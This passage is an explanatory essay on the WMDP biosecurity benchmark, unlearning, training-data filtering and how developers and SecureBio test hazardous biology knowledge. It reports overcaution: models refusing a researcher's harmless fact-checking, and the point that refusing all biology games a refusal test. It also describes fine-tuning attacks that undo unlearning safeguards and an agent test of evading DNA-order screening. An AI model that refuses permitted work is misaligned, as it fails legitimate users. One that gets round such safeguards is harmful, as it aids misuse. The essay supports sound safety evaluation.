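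Some new methods do not try to delete knowledge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, freeze the original parameters and insert small detachable modules that disrupt the unwanted knowledge. Removing the modules restores the original model. A closed provider might find this convenient, since it could serve the restricted and the full version from the same parameters. In an open-weight model it would offer very little protection, because anyone could remove the modules.

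### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to filter the material out of the model's training data. Li and colleagues had objected that fine-tuning can undo such filtering, but their own method, RMU, turned out to be much more vulnerable to fine-tuning.

In the main experiment of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, 8–9% of the total. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last phase of training to a second model to check whether they were about the hazardous subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing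 power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training withstood. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, without targeting biology, quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

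This is what one would expect if filtering keeps a model from learning a subject and unlearning mostly hides what it has learned. An attacker can undo the hiding with a little training on almost anything, but has to teach a filtered model the subject, which is slower but still possible. When Rosati and colleagues attacked one of the filtered models, its protection lasted longer than that of the unlearned models but eventually failed too.

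Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models by giving them passages containing the answers, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is true of a single fact, but less obviously true of a long project in which the model has to connect many facts.

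The models in this experiment were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one got about half of WMDP-Bio right. A much larger model might infer some of the missing material from what the filter left in. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Rathi and Radford's *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls filtering promising for open-weight models, but warns that it is costly on large datasets and that filters make mistakes.

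The newest work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines the two approaches by filtering the training data and suppressing the unwanted knowledge repeatedly during training, instead of once at the end. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. For models that already exist, however, unlearning is still the only one of these options that does not require retraining from scratch.

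## How have WMDP scores been used, and what do they show?

Unlearning researchers, such as Xiao and colleagues in 2026, still use WMDP-Bio much as Li and colleagues intended. They mostly test small open-weight models that score around 65–75% before unlearning, so the scores have plenty of room to fall.

Other people use WMDP to describe models as they are. It is one of the ready-made tests in Inspect Evals, a collection that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, which its maintainers were still updating in February 2026, lets a researcher put the biology, chemistry or cybersecurity questions to a model with one command. The model has to write out the letter of its answer, whereas Li and colleagues read the answer off the model's probabilities. The two methods can give different scores, especially for a model that refuses to answer. Being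 in the collection makes WMDP easy for a government to use, but it doesn't show that the UK government has based any decision on a WMDP score.

Researchers also use the questions to track models' progress. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Lennart Justen, a WMDP co-author from SecureBio, tested 27 models from the major AI companies on eight biology benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio.

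### Scores in developers' own documents

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a model card describing what it can do and how they tested it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes a chart of scores on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and two other multiple-choice tests. Google shuffled the answer options 100 times and averaged the results, so that a model's tendency to pick a particular letter would not affect its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than its predecessors on every test in the chart.

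Google nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for serious help with biological and similar weapons. The company relied on open-ended questions graded by experts, and the WMDP result was supporting evidence at most. The experts found the answers more detailed and accurate than before, but the model did not consistently get a user through the hardest steps.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, publishes exact figures, which makes it the best source for recent scores. The table below combines GPT-4's score with those in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). (xAI now does business as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the launch of Grok 4.5 to July.) The last column gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a harder test from SecureBio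 and the Center for AI Safety that concerns problems in the laboratory.

| Model | Date | WMDP-Bio | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 82.2% | – |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 55% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 54% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% | 67.4% |

WMDP-Bio scores rose by less than nine points in over two years, and most of that rise came by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had reached about 87%. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the test hardly distinguishes them. The drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 was about 11 questions out of 1,273. At a score of about 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,273), or 0.8 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining errors may also come from faulty questions, in which case no model should be expected to reach 100%.

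WMDP-Bio scores barely changed between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, even though results on other biology tests shifted more. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 scored 80.7% on a set of practical laboratory questions, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5, but its score on an open-ended test of finding mistakes in protocols fell from 87.0% to 79.6%.

### A threshold that xAI dropped

xAI once considered giving WMDP-Bio a formal role in its release decisions. In a draft risk framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave 65% as an example of a threshold, right beside GPT-4's score of 82.2%. Under the draft, safeguards would count as adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the thresholds, so xAI presumably meant the score with the safeguards switched on. A knowledgeable model could then pass only by refusing a large share of the questions. But Li and colleagues had picked those questions because they were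 mild enough to publish, and a model that refused them would be of little use to an ordinary virologist.

In its final framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) still listed WMDP among its benchmarks, but now made release depend on how a model responds to private biology and chemistry queries that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The model has to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries. xAI (2025) kept this rule in its December update. In June 2026, xAI (2026) described its testing for biological risk without naming a benchmark.

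WMDP scores still appear in the model cards, but it is hard to tell what effect they have. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's hazardous knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" even though the model scored 90.9% on WMDP-Bio, and made a similar judgement about Grok 4.6. The June framework's sections on assessing and accepting risk give no numerical limit, so an outsider can't tell what score would have been too high.

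### What a low score shows

Developers agree with Li and colleagues that a high WMDP score is less informative than a low one. Google says the information in its multiple-choice tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm, and xAI cautions that a high score means greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk".

When the benchmark came out, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told Time that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that it is easy to test whether a model can answer questions, but that such a test may not show whether the information has been removed from the model. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the team had checked this in several ways and expected the removal to be robust. Hendrycks and Bogen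 agreed that developers should not rely on any single safeguard.

Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments later supported Bogen. But this does not make every low score worthless. What a low score shows depends on how the model came by it:

- If the model never learned the material, the score is good evidence that it can't supply the knowledge from memory, although it may still be able to use a passage that the user gives it.
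- If someone has applied unlearning, the knowledge may come back with a little retraining, so the score describes the model only as it stands.
- If the model refuses to answer, the score may reflect its safeguards and show nothing about what it knows.

Testers can work around refusals, but their methods have drawbacks. xAI switches its safeguards off, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, which may distort it if a model refuses harder questions more often. The distortion could be large. In an earlier assessment of an OpenAI model, SecureBio noted that two other models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests.

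Even in the best case, Wang's use of "safe" is too broad, because WMDP covers only three kinds of misuse and a model that knows little about viruses may be dangerous in other ways.

### Why a high score is no longer informative

Suppose that any model able to give serious help with a biological weapon would also score high on WMDP-Bio. A low score would then be strong evidence that a model can't give such help. What a high score shows depends on how often harmless models score high too. It multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

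P(high score | dangerous) / P(high score | harmless)

In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, and every dangerous model scores high. If half of all harmless models also score high, a high score doubles the odds to 2 to 9 and raises the chance to 18%. If every harmless model at the frontier scores high, a high score leaves the chance at 10%. This last case is close to the present situation. Leading models no longer get low scores, which are the only results that could now reveal much about them.

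The same reasoning applies to single questions. A question that every model gets right can't help distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Ellison and colleagues at RAND used item response theory to assess dual-use biology benchmarks. Examiners also use this statistical method to estimate how well each question separates stronger from weaker candidates.

A developer whose model scores high on WMDP-Bio can no longer cite the benchmark as a reason to think the model is harmless. This matters if the developer's policy requires precautions unless it can rule a danger out. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could give such help, but they still considered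 the decision largely justified because the tests did not rule it out either.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. WMDP scores closely tracked general capability. A model that learns more science will usually learn more hazardous science too, so this is not a fault in the questions. But a higher WMDP score may show little more than that the model is better at most things. Unlearning researchers avoid this problem by reporting MMLU scores alongside WMDP scores.

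### How WMDP compares with other tests

Ho and Berg compared the three public benchmarks that developers used most often to assess biological risk in mid-2025: WMDP, VCT and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about everyday research tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse. They judged VCT much more informative about real danger than the other two. Its questions concern practical problems in working with viruses that infect animals, and often depend on experience that people rarely write down. LAB-Bench covers biology in general. One part asks models to find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, but with textbook-style questions. At the time, VCT was the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated.

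They were cautious about VCT too, because multiple-choice questions almost always leave out complications that matter in practice. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, has since reviewed the field in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). He describes the review as mostly about what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. WMDP's scores are further from such an estimate than those of most of its successors, but no written test provides one.

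### The case for keeping it

WMDP is cheap to run, but the strongest reason to keep it is that it is public, while many of the alternatives are secret. Ho and Berg found that developers often said so little about their private tests that readers had to take the results on trust. Outsiders also rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test. Only public benchmarks gave results that were easy to compare between companies and over time.

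A test that leading models have saturated can still be useful for weaker ones. Developers can use it to check whether filtering the training data worked, or whether a small open-weight model has learned more virology than they expected. Wang told Time that the team hoped all open-source developers would adopt WMDP as one of their main benchmarks. It is probably most useful to them now, since many can't afford a panel of virologists and their models are more likely to score below the saturation level.

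Because the WMDP questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose. A surprisingly high score from a small model would therefore need a second test to confirm it. Training on the answers would only raise a score, so it can't explain a low one.

### What SecureBio did next

SecureBio later added more practical tests to its multiple-choice ones, as it had planned in its comments to NIST. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the team's work in 2025, describes a move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully" expands what someone could do to cause harm.

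VCT was the main product of that year. It has 322 questions, each of which describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* notes that the designers looked for knowledge important in the laboratory and hard to find on the web, and had other experts review the questions. In the standard format, a model must mark every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones, so a blind guess is much less likely to succeed than on WMDP. With five statements, for example, there are 32 ways to mark the list, which gives a blind guess about a 3% chance.

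Virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. The best models had reached 35.4% by January 2025, according to xAI's draft. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a second version of VCT, which SecureBio made harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts, so its score on the original probably doesn't depend much on them.

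VCT scores are harder to compare than WMDP scores, because testers use the questions in different ways. Google used an early version with a single correct answer per question. xAI first reported 60% and 71% for two versions of Grok 4 on the text-only questions, and later gave 55% for Grok 4. SpaceXAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6, which is higher than SecureBio's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but different organisations ran the tests, so Grok doesn't necessarily know more virology.

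SecureBio also built tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. One test, which SecureBio ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, requires the agent to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the published results, depending on the task. Another test measures whether an agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. WMDP consists of isolated questions, so it can't test whether a model can connect many steps in this way.

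SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. OpenAI normally runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous biology requests before the user gets an answer. With these classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout. Two models with the same WMDP score could differ completely in how often they refuse dangerous requests.

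To test refusals in general, SecureBio uses BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. Some are hazardous requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users, and others are harmless questions that it should answer. The harmless questions are needed because a model could get a perfect score on the hazardous prompts by refusing to discuss biology at all. Overly cautious models also hinder researchers. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the review, but got refusals from nearly every model and finished the checking by hand.

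SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that refusals can also change after release. The share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Over one week, the share of harmless prompts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced both changes to the developers' blocking systems. A knowledge test like WMDP, which developers run once with the safeguards off, would not detect these changes.

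SecureBio has also worked on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models. Mueller and Donoughe report that it gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data, and that developers used these directly in designing several leading models. Mueller and Donoughe do not name the models or say how much the filtering reduced hazardous knowledge. They also say it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and they made that question a priority for 2026.

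It is unclear whether SecureBio still reports WMDP scores. The knowledge tests it lists for GPT-6.2 Astra are the two versions of VCT and three others of its own, but not WMDP. When SecureBio launched its public dashboard of model scores, it promised to include all of its evaluation scores, on more than a dozen measures, and mentioned VCT and some newer tests but not WMDP. However, Cai, a member of the SecureBio team, said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that a dashboard then in development included tests from other organisations, so WMDP may be among them. None of this amounts to a criticism of WMDP, which SecureBio may have left out of the Astra report simply because another score near 90% would have told OpenAI very little.
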